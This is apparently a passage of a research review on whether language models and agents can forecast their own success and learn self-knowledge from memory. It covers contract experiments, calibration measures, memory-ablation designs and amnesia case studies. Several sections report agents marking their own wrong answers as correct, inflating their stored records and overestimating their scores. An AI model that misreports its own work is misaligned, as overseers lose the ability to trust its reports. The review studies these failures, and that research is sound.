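Zeng and colleagues score each model against a dummy predictor that always gives the model's most common outcome or its average rate. If a model's answers change on 5% of prompts, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but has a skill of zero. The maximum skill is 1, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged +0.147.

The dummy predictor uses the rate at which this particular model changes its answers, and the model has no record of that rate. A model's predictions could contain a fair amount of information about individual cases and still score near zero because they get the overall rate wrong. In that case, giving the model a record of that rate might help a lot. The benchmark doesn't test this, and Zeng and colleagues list memory among the features of real systems that it leaves out.

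Researchers still dispute whether any of this involves privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own way of choosing outputs, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. Lindsey thinks a model predicts itself better than other models do because it has access to its own learned concepts, which need not involve any awareness of its own processing. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage in self-prediction. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model could.

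### Why knowing single answers isn't enough

A model can have some idea of which questions it will get wrong and almost no idea of how it tends to behave. These findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. Ackerman's games are about knowledge, while most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations are about conduct, such as lying or giving in to a user. A model may take "would you do this?" as a question about what it ought to do. In a follow-up experiment on wording, Blandfort and Pawar found that 72% of individual answers from a description were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when the same question was about AI in general.

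When a model describes itself, it also has no particular question to simulate, and getting better at predicting single answers doesn't seem to make it better at predicting rates. When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 to predict features of its next response, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its predicted rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

Even with every question in view, a model can rank the questions within each subject perfectly and still get the subjects in the wrong order. Suppose it answers ten questions in chemistry and ten in law, and believes that chemistry is harder:

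| | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Forecast for each question it gets right | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Forecast for each question it gets wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average forecast | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Actual rate | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In both subjects, the model is always more confident about the questions it gets right than the ones it gets wrong. But it expects to do better in law, where it does half as well. Ackerman found errors of this kind in the delegate game. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted when models passed on a question pointed the wrong way. For instance, several models passed more often on factual questions with numeric answers, although they were better than average at those.

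The model could use a record to correct this error without getting better at judging any single question. If its notes contained earlier results with similar rates in the two subjects, it could lower all its forecasts for law and raise all those for chemistry. That would be a clear gain from experience, provided the model used the results when forecasting.

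## Do models learn from their own successes and failures?

After seeing how their earlier attempts turned out, many models lower their forecasts of success to a more realistic level. There is much less evidence that they learn which tasks they will fail. A record of past attempts can also mislead a model if the model graded its own work too generously or rewrote its notes until they lost important details.

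### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues had models act as software contractors. A model receives nine offers one after another, each for a short Python task. It states how likely it is to succeed and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the program, earning $1 if the program passes every test and losing $1 otherwise. The earlier contracts stay in the context window, along with the model's programs, their results and its total profit. A model that declines a contract never finds out whether it would have succeeded.

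The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models they had tested could solve and 193 that none of them could. The 512 (2⁹) sequences of nine contracts cover every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts are solvable. A model that accepts everything or declines everything therefore breaks even on average. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

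Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer and fewer contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half, the ideal rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable with experience. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. On the ninth contract, every model still gave an average forecast above 50%.

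The models' decisions were sensible given these forecasts. Each model almost always accepted a contract when its forecast was above some threshold and declined when it was below. The threshold shows how much a model dislikes losing money. Suppose a model with no profit so far is indifferent between accepting and declining at a forecast of 75%. If staying at zero is worth 0 to it and gaining $1 is worth 1, then the value x of losing $1 must satisfy 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × x = 0. This gives x = −3, so the model weighs a loss three times as heavily as an equal gain. Barkan and colleagues calculated these values for every level of profit and found that all the models were risk-averse.

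A consistent rule doesn't help much if the forecast is wrong. A model that gives every task an 80% chance of success expects to earn 0.80 − 0.20 = $0.60 per contract, so it accepts them all, but it earns nothing because the true success rate is 50%. If the model only accepted contracts with a forecast of at least 75%, it would reject them all once its forecasts fell from 80% to 74%. This is why the models accepted far fewer contracts after a fairly small drop in their forecasts.

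### Level and discrimination

The profitable models may not have learned which tasks they could do, because a model can also earn more by becoming more pessimistic about every task. The level of a model's forecasts is their average compared with its success rate. Its discrimination is how reliably it gives higher forecasts to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it will fail.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

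Suppose a model will succeed at tasks 1 and 3 and fail at tasks 2 and 4, and accepts any contract with a forecast above 50%. The table shows its forecasts before it has a record and three ways in which a record might change them:

| | Before | Lower level only | Better discrimination only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (success) | 90% | 60% | 95% | 65% |
| Task 2 (failure) | 86% | 56% | 70% | 40% |
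| Task 3 (success) | 84% | 54% | 90% | 60% |
| Task 4 (failure) | 60% | 30% | 65% | 35% |
| Average forecast (true rate 50%) | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Profit | $0 | $1 | $0 | $2 |

In the second column, the model has subtracted 30 points from every forecast. It still wrongly expects task 2 to go better than task 3, but it now declines task 4 and makes a profit. In the third column, it ranks the tasks perfectly but earns nothing, because it still accepts them all. We therefore can't tell from profit alone which kind of learning has happened.

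In the contract experiment, mostly the models' overall level of confidence changed. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve over the nine contracts, although its profit did. GPT 4.1's AUROC improved slightly with no increase in profit, and several smaller models got worse at distinguishing the tasks they would succeed at from those they would fail.

Even a large rise in AUROC would have been weak evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers chose tasks that either all the models could solve or none could, so a model could not learn from them how its own abilities differed from the others'.

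The result is also harder to interpret because the instructions told each model that accepting a contract and failing showed it had been overconfident and should be more judicious. Each model saw this before its first contract, so the instructions alone can't explain why it changed later. But a model may have followed that advice after reading about a failure, without estimating how often it fails. An experiment would need a placebo record to separate these explanations.

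### Can models learn where they are weak?

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested more directly how closely forecasts follow a record of past results. They asked 26 open models that answer questions about images to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects and reading charts. Without a record, the forecasts were off by an average of 22 percentage points. Showing each model 15 of its earlier answers to the same kind of question, marked right or wrong, reduced the error to 12 points. Showing the same answers without the marks reduced it only to 19. Most of the improvement therefore came from the marks rather than from seeing more examples of the task or of the model's own writing.

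An error of 12 points is close to the best possible with 15 results. If a model's true accuracy is 72%, its score on 15 questions has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 15), or about 0.12, and differs from the true accuracy by about 9 points on average. The more accurate models did about as well as they would have by repeating the score in the record, while the less accurate ones mostly forecast a higher score.

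However, each record covered the same kind of task that the model had to forecast. Knowing one's own weaknesses should also make it possible to anticipate trouble with new kinds of task. Kim and Moon therefore trained three of the models on their own measured accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Before training, these models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, their average forecasts were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. But when asked which of two new kinds of task they would do better on, they answered correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Picking the task on which other models had the higher average accuracy gave the right answer 94% to 96% of the time.

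A model trained on another model's results learned that model's level instead of its own. Two models trained on a weaker model's results underestimated themselves by 8 to 9 points. This is good evidence for the source claim about level, because the models' forecasts depended on whose results they were trained on. For discrimination, none of the three models gained a reliable advantage from training on its own results rather than another model's.

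A model can get better at telling its future successes from its failures if developers train it to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete a household task in a text-based game. The training rewarded confidence that matched the eventual outcome. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. Training the agent only to state its confidence in the right format raised it by 0.02, which could have been chance. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara didn't compare this with training on another agent's outcomes, so what the agent learned may not be specific to itself.

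Becoming more cautious won't help every model either. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that all the models it tested were overconfident before starting command-line tasks, by 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for Qwen3.5-9B on one benchmark. But Kim and Moon found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated their accuracy on visual tasks by 12 and 18 points. If a record mostly teaches these models to be careful, it will make their forecasts worse. A third recent model, GPT-6.1 Terra, forecast 86% accuracy and scored 87%. Yet it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, which was one of its best tasks. Kim and Moon didn't give any of these proprietary models a record, so we don't know whether newer models make better use of one.

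*LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of learning. It keeps a model's weights fixed and measures how accurately the model estimates its abilities in different domains from records of its interactions that contain noisy feedback.

### Does seeing its own work help a model?

An agent often has to judge its work before anyone tells it the outcome. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such judgments on 100 software tasks that required changes to several files. Predictors estimated the chance that the agent attempting the task would succeed. Before the attempt, the predictor could read the code but not change or run it. During the attempt, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change.

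| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast at 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC at 75% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

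All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the finished work, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the predictor gave it a 45% chance of success, because the actor would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a plausible-looking solution, the predictor gave it 82%, but the solution failed.

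Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. This brought GPT's average forecast much closer to its true success rate, but confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

The researchers also asked the predictor to look for bugs before giving its estimate. GPT lowered its forecasts by almost the same amount for good solutions (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). A simple statistical correction of its original forecasts would have worked better. Claude lowered its forecasts by 8 points for good solutions and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini by 5 and 18. This suggests that Claude and Gemini found some real problems, but neither difference was statistically significant.

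Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 499 software tasks, in which the model doing the work gave a forecast after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude became less confident in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, possibly because that study used a separate run to judge the work and told it to look for signs of confusion. The two studies also used different tasks and different versions of Claude. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and later fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on the tasks they would complete, then slowly became confident on the others too.

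Newer models make different errors, but not always smaller ones. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated how their finished programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. On one program, both newer models recognized that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

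None of these agents had a record of how their earlier attempts had turned out, so the results provide little evidence about learning from experience. They do suggest that a log of everything an agent did may be of little use for forecasting if it leaves out whether the work succeeded.

### Feedback and combined skills

The tasks in a record usually differ somewhat from the next one. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict their performance on tasks that combine two domains, such as arithmetic and logic. For each of 112 such tasks, a model stated its confidence that it would answer correctly.

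Wang's error measure takes the gap between forecast and actual accuracy on each combined task, subtracts the corresponding gap for the task's main domain alone, and averages the results across tasks. If a model is off by 60 points on a combined task and by 10 points in the main domain, the task contributes 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The 16 models scored between 0.43 and 0.76. Every model was more than 73% confident on average but right less than 54% of the time.

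The overconfidence is clear, but the error measure probably exaggerates how much harder the combined tasks are to predict. If a model answers a task once, its accuracy is either 0 or 1. A model that correctly predicts it will get half of such tasks right will be off by 0.50 on every one, while its forecast for a whole domain could be almost exactly right. Because the measure subtracts the single-domain error, a model can also improve its score by predicting single domains less accurately.

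MIRROR also tested the effect of feedback. Models received feedback on their answers in one domain and then bet between 1 and 10 points on new answers, both in that domain and in an unrelated one. Wang subtracted the average bet in the unrelated domain from the average bet in the domain with feedback. The difference was close to zero for most of the 15 models, and Wang concluded that experience doesn't update their self-knowledge.

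That conclusion is too broad, because the measure detects only changes that differ between subjects. If a model fails at arithmetic and lowers its bets by three points in both arithmetic and history, the difference remains zero. The result is therefore compatible with Kim and Moon's finding that models did adjust their overall level of confidence. The two studies suggest that feedback can make a model more cautious without teaching it where to be cautious, though they used different models and tasks.

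Wang also showed models their own scores by domain before giving them tasks that they could attempt alone or hand over. In their weak domains, models attempted alone and got wrong 60.0% of the work without the scores and 60.5% with them. This share fell to 51.4% when Wang added an instruction on how to act on the scores. It fell to 14.3% when a separate program used the scores to decide what the model could attempt, but this drop is partly automatic, since a model can't fail at work that it isn't allowed to do. An accurate record may therefore not visibly change what a model does, even if it would have changed the model's forecasts.

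### When a model grades its own work

So far, the recorded outcomes have been correct. In normal use, an agent often has no test to run, so it decides for itself whether it succeeded and stores that judgment. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the Echo Gap. When models graded their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

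The researchers then studied an agent that turns questions into database queries. For each of 1,534 questions, it retrieved the four most similar past attempts, wrote a query, graded the result and stored it. It marked 90% of its correct queries as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones. Since it answered 54% of the questions correctly, the share of attempts that its record would show as successes is about

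0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.76 = 0.84.

An agent that forecast its success from this record would predict 84%, which is 30 points too high. A longer record would only make the agent more certain of the wrong number. The record would also be a poor guide to which kinds of question the agent gets wrong, since right and wrong answers received similar marks. Asadolahi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the queries but didn't measure the agent's forecasts, so these conclusions are inferences from their figures.

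The errors can also build on each other. The agent made more mistakes when more of the attempts it retrieved were wrong ones it had marked as correct. In the end, 42% of the attempts it trusted were wrong. The researchers calculated that generous grading alone would have produced 28%.

Even so, the agent did slightly better with its self-graded memory (54.0%) than with no memory (52.4%). It reached 56.9% when the researchers removed the good marks from suspicious attempts, such as queries that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. These checks work because they don't depend on the agent's own grading.

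Regrading the answers with a stronger model helps less than checking them against outside sources, because the stronger model tends to make the same mistakes. For the factual questions, the correlation between Haiku's stored grades and the truth was 0.22. Regrading with GPT-5.4 raised it to only 0.32, while checking against outside sources raised it to 0.81.

### When a model rewrites its lessons

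Many memory systems have the model write general lessons and revise them after each new task, instead of keeping the original attempts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles where a model must work out the rule that changes one colored grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. After ten rounds of updating its lessons one puzzle at a time, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles.

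A model may solve some puzzles by luck, so some decline is likely when researchers select puzzles it has just solved and test it on them again. But GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 when it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, so luck doesn't explain the result. In ten runs of the experiment on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten rounds.

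More capable models have the same problem when they manage their own notes. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it still benefited overall.

Zhang's web page about the study in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* gives an example of a lesson that lost useful detail. The task was to recolor the largest object in a grid. In the first version of the lesson, the solver had to compute a measure such as "max size". After 50 rounds, the lesson referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the solver could no longer learn from it what to look for.

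Notes about a model's own failures could deteriorate in the same way. For example, rewriting might turn "I failed three of four Rust tasks that changed several files" into "complex tasks need extra care". The second note could still make the agent more cautious, but it omits the failure rate and the kind of task, which the agent needs to distinguish tasks it will probably fail from those it will probably complete. The puzzle experiments measured only how well models solved tasks, so researchers would still have to test whether rewriting notes makes a model's forecasts of its own success worse.

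Keeping the original attempts avoids much of the damage. When agents could choose what to store, they mostly kept the raw attempts, and they solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. The difference is less clear after a single failure. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent retried 85 failed bug fixes with either the full transcript of its first attempt or a short lesson from it. The repair rate was 3.5 percentage points lower with the lesson, but the interval ran from 14.1 points lower to 8.2 points higher, so the study doesn't show which is better. Keeping the original attempts and their outcomes is also useful for self-prediction, because someone can recount them if the agent's summary is wrong.

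## What does removing the memory show?

The most direct way to test whether an agent's forecasts depend on its record is to remove the record and ask for the forecasts again. This is called memory ablation. If the forecasts get worse, something in the memory was helping, though not necessarily the information about the agent's own successes and failures. If they stay the same, the agent may have learned nothing from its experience, or may have stored what it learned somewhere else.

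### Five versions of the memory

A good ablation experiment uses several versions of the memory, each containing a little more of the real record than the last. Researchers change only the predictor's memory and keep the actor's conditions the same, so they can score every forecast against the same behavior.

| What the predictor's memory contains | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model could have made the same forecast from its training prior or by working it out on the spot |
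| Unrelated text of equal length | Any text in memory would have changed the forecast |
| Notes on its past tasks, without the outcomes | The record only shows the model what the tasks are like |
| Its own outcomes, shuffled among the tasks | The model only learns how often it succeeds overall |
| The intact record | (none) |

An unrelated memory can serve as a placebo, showing whether adding any text at all changes a model's behavior. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) measured how memories affect which news outlets six models cite, and included a memory about houseplants as a control. On average, this memory produced no detectable change in any of five measures. Two models seemed to respond, and one, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often. With 30 combinations of model and measure, one or two such results could easily be chance, but they are a reason to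 run the control on each model separately.

*VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gave models an unrelated passage in place of real memories. The passage was about sunny weather, a sleeping cat and a woman who likes to cook dumplings. None of the three models solved more tasks with it than with no memory. However, the passage didn't match the real memories in length, and a long memory might distract a model in ways that a few sentences don't.

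Notes without outcomes are a stricter control because they still describe the model's own past jobs. A model that reads descriptions of its last 80 jobs learns what kind of work to expect, and could adjust its forecast without knowing how any job went. Kim and Moon's experiment on visual tasks included this comparison, and most of the improvement appeared only when the earlier answers were marked right or wrong.

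The shuffled and intact records have the same tasks, outcomes, overall success rate, format and length. They differ only in which outcome is paired with which task, so a model that forecasts better with the intact record must have used that pairing. *RaMem* (2026) similarly kept the content of every memory but swapped details such as dates and sessions between memories, and the system then retrieved memories and answered questions less accurately.

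### What each version can reveal

Suppose a coding agent has attempted 80 bug fixes. It succeeded on 32 of 40 in Python (80%) and 16 of 40 in Rust (40%), and these happen to be its true rates. Before it has a record, it expects 80% in both languages, and it holds this view as firmly as if it had already seen ten attempts in each. The notes show that many of the Rust bugs involve several files, so after reading them it lowers its expectation for Rust to 70%. Shuffling spreads the 48 successes evenly on average, which leaves 24 in each language. The formula from the earlier worked example then gives these forecasts:

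| Memory | Python (true rate 80%) | Rust (true rate 40%) | Average (true rate 60%) | Gap (true gap 40 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Notes without outcomes | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 |
| Shuffled outcomes | 64% | 62% | 63% | 2 |
| Intact record | 80% | 46% | 63% | 34 |

The average forecast is the same with the shuffled record as with the intact one, because shuffling doesn't change how often the agent succeeded. Researchers should compare the shuffled record with the notes to test whether the agent has learned from its own outcomes how often it succeeds overall. They should compare the intact record with the shuffled one to test whether it has learned where it is weak. Even then, Rust may be hard for every model, so they should also try records from another model.

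In this example, the shuffled record lowers the Python forecast from the correct 80% to 64%. The difference between the intact and shuffled records therefore includes both the benefit of true information and the damage from false information. A developer who wants to know how much the record helps should compare the intact record with the notes instead.

A wrong memory isn't always worse than none, though. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) copied agents' runs at the point where they first had to continue from their saved notes. The researchers continued each run with its own notes, blank notes, or notes of the same length from a different task, and kept everything else the same. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank notes and by 11.5 with the wrong ones. The study measured success rather than self-prediction, but the same method would work just as well for forecasts.

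Shuffling can also fail to remove the information. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), agents kept records of which agents were worth asking. The researchers shuffled which agent each record was about, but 47 of the 144 records about agents with useful evidence were still matched to an agent with useful evidence. Half of these were agents' records about themselves, which the shuffle had left in place.

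Short records have the same problem. In the earlier log of 20 bug fixes, five failed, including three of the four Rust fixes. In about a quarter of all random shuffles, at least two of the four Rust bugs would still be marked as failures, so the shuffled log would still make Rust look difficult. Researchers should use many shuffles, or choose ones that give both languages the same failure rate. They also have to remove other clues to the outcome. If the notes on a job contain an error message, a careful reader can tell that the job failed even if its label is changed to "success".

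Finally, changing the memory can change a forecast even if the model didn't use what the memory contained. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested memory in systems that control robots. On one task, replacing the memory with one that held a different fact changed 14.2% of outcomes. But replacing it with one that held the same fact changed 13.1%, and altering the stored numbers by the smallest possible amount changed 11.9%. Almost any change to the memory seems to have had about the same effect. A self-prediction experiment should therefore measure how much forecasts vary when nothing important has changed, for instance by rewording the record or repeating the question.

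### How much experience does it take?

If forecasts improve because of the record, a longer record should usually improve them more. Researchers can test this by giving the predictor records of 5, 20 or 80 episodes. The main alternative explanation is that reading about failures makes the model more cautious, regardless of how many there were.

Suppose again that an agent expects to succeed 80% of the time and really succeeds 50% of the time. One version of the agent weighs its results against its prior as in the earlier example. Another version lowers its forecast to 60% as soon as it reads about any failure and then leaves it there. The table gives the typical error of each in percentage points, taking into account that a short record may be unusually good or bad:

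| Episodes in the record | Weighs its results | Only becomes more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 80 | 6 | 10 |

With only five episodes, the agent that has learned almost nothing makes the better forecasts, and it is still slightly ahead at 20. An experiment with one short record could therefore lead us to the wrong explanation, but plotting forecast accuracy against the number of episodes would make the difference clear.

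Researchers need to pad the shorter records with unrelated text. Otherwise, the longer records will give the model more text as well as more experience. They should also draw several different sets of five episodes, because one set provides little evidence about the agent. The curve may flatten early because the memory system retrieves only a fixed number of episodes, however many it has stored, rather than because the agent has stopped learning from its record.

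### Freezing a memory

*CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used a related technique. Its agent, CaliMem, looks for the best subset of a dataset for training another machine-learning model. It proposes a rule for selecting data, trains the model on the selection, sees the score and tries again, up to 15 times. Its memory contains the rules it has tried, their scores, and its own conclusions about what works.

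These conclusions tended to be too broad. In one run, an agent combined a filter with a rule that balanced the categories in the data, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent concluded that balancing doesn't help and never came back to it. CaliMem therefore has to predict each score before the trial and explain the prediction. When it expected a gain of 0.01 from the same step and saw a loss of 0.007, it concluded only that balancing doesn't work with that filter.

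To test how useful the memory was, the researchers froze it after a certain number of trials and gave it to a fresh agent, which had to predict the scores of rules that the original agent tried later. The prediction error was smaller when the memory covered more trials, and larger for trials further in the future.

This is a good design because the fresh agent has no other access to the earlier work, and the frozen memory can't change while the agent makes its predictions. But the agent may improve simply because the memory contains the score of a nearly identical rule, since agents in this kind of search often change one setting at a time. Shuffling the scores among the rules would show whether it matters which score belongs to which rule. Comparing equally similar rules would show whether the memory is useful for anything beyond the nearest example.

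CaliMem also forecasts the results of experiments rather than its own behavior, so its forecasts can improve without it learning anything about itself. To test self-prediction, researchers could freeze a coding agent's log after 5, 20 and 80 jobs, give each version to a fresh copy of the agent, and ask each copy to predict how many of the next hundred jobs it will fail.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system separately. On two kinds of biological task, adding memory alone improved the final score by 0.44 and 1.71 points, while adding prediction alone changed it by −0.09 and +0.54. Adding prediction to memory improved the score by a further 0.54 and 1.65 points. This suggests that predictions help most when the agent can store what it learns from its errors, but each trial was a single training run, so the scores are noisy.

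### What people with amnesia know about themselves

Research on amnesia shows why it is hard to interpret a forecast that doesn't change when the memory is removed. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which holds particular events, from semantic memory, which holds facts. A person without episodic memory is somewhat like an agent that has lost its log of past jobs.

In *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) tested W.J., an 18-year-old student with a concussion. Five days after her injury, she couldn't recall any events from the previous six months, which included her whole time at college. She still rated how well 80 traits described her at college, and she gave similar ratings four weeks later, when her memories had returned.

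She might have based her first ratings on what she was like in high school, much as a model might rely on its training prior. That could explain some of her accuracy, but probably not all of it, because her ratings of her high-school self correlated at only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, while the two sets of college ratings correlated at 0.74. The researchers also point out that the trait words may have brought back a few memories that their test of episodic memory missed.

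K.C. permanently lost all memory of events in his life after a motorcycle accident, which also changed his personality. The psychologist Endel Tulving had him rate his own personality twice, and 78% of the ratings agreed. His ratings also agreed with his mother's ratings of him 73% of the time. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that his ratings matched his mother's view of his personality after the accident, not before it.

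Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, describe D.B., a 78-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen after a heart attack. He couldn't recall anything he had ever done, and he had forgotten many facts, including the year of his birth. He and his daughter each rated him on the same list of 60 traits, and then each rated her.

*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer’s Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) reports a different result for K.R., a 76-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease. Her ratings of herself were very consistent but didn't match what her daughter or her caregiver thought of her. They matched her daughter's description of her before the disease, and matched her son-in-law's description of her from that time even better. K.R. also described her daughter well, but not the caregiver,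 whom she had met after becoming ill.

| Patient | Ratings compared | Correlation | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| W.J. | Herself, during and after amnesia | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| W.J. | Herself, and her boyfriend's ratings of her | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D.B. | Himself, one week apart | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| D.B. | Himself, and his daughter's ratings of him | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| D.B. | His ratings of his daughter, and her own | 0.23 | 0.61 |
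| K.R. | Herself, two weeks apart | 0.86 | not tested |
| K.R. | Herself, and her daughter's ratings of her now | 0.31 | not tested |
| K.R. | Herself, and her daughter's ratings of her before the disease | 0.59 | not tested |

Part of this agreement reflects what people are like in general, just as a model can predict itself fairly well from the average of other models. D.B.'s ratings of himself correlated at 0.30 with the ratings that other people's children gave their own parents. His daughter's ratings of him matched his own much better, so he seemed to know something about himself in particular.

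A language model that still rates itself accurately after its episodes are deleted may still have learned about itself from experience. W.J., K.C. and D.B. also rated themselves accurately despite their memory loss, and K.C. knew about a personality that he had only had since his accident. Either he had learned about it without remembering how, or he could work out what he was like each time someone asked.

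### Stored summaries or introspection?

Klein thinks that people store summaries of their traits. The main evidence in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* (Klein, 2013) comes from healthy people. If they decided whether they were friendly by recalling friendly things they had done, answering that question should help them recall such an event faster immediately afterwards. In more than a dozen studies, it usually didn't. People apparently form the summary "I am friendly" while the events are happening, and can later use it without recalling the events.

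This explains the difference between K.C. and K.R. quite well, because K.C. could still learn new facts, including facts about his own character, and K.R. could not. D.B. is harder to explain because he had lost many facts as well as his memories of events. Klein and his colleagues propose that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other facts. But they infer this partly from patients like D.B., so his case can't also confirm it.

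Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that such patients don't need a stored summary. To decide whether they are independent, they could imagine having a problem and notice whether they would first try to solve it alone. The researchers call this introspective computation. It closely resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed for language models. Introspective computation would explain why D.B. could describe himself but not his daughter, since he couldn't consult her inclinations in the same way. The researchers think the most likely explanation for K.R. is that she could imagine her behavior but no longer understood how other people would judge it.

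Other patients make the choice harder:

- *Who Are You?* studied seven people who could no longer form new memories of facts and events. Over a year their ratings of themselves were stable, but they fitted their caregivers' descriptions of them before the brain injury better than descriptions of them now. If they could have read off their current inclinations, one would expect them to have done better. This favors Klein's account.
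- *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes R, an amnesic man who became more outgoing after his injury but still saw himself as somewhat closer to his earlier, reserved self. The researchers blame his amnesia. But his injury included the medial prefrontal cortex, which Juskenaite and colleagues think supports introspective computation, so his case fits both accounts.
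- Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, tested S.G., who had lost memories of his past and was less certain about his own traits. In Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, by contrast, knowledge of one's traits survives in every group of patients that Klein and his colleagues had studied. Lower certainty doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, but it suggests that losing the past can affect self-knowledge in some way.

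Stored summaries seem to explain more of these cases, though most of the evidence comes from individual patients and from relatives who may be wrong about them. With language models, researchers can choose exactly what to delete and when, so they don't have to wait for the right patient to settle the question.

### Deleting what the model learned

Many agents store summaries of past episodes, so deleting the episodes may leave their self-knowledge intact. An agent might still have the note "I usually fail on Rust bugs that involve several files" after someone has deleted the records of the jobs that the note summarizes.

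*Forget the Lineage* (2026) ran a memory system on conversations from LoCoMo, and the model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 messages. Deleting a message doesn't delete the memories that came from it. The researchers also found that one version of mem0, a popular memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a profile can likewise stay active after the interaction that supported it is gone.

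*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) tries to solve this by withdrawing everything that depends on a deleted item and restoring only what is still valid. But the system needs a record of which memories came from which. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that this record may no longer exist once a model has merged its experiences into summaries.

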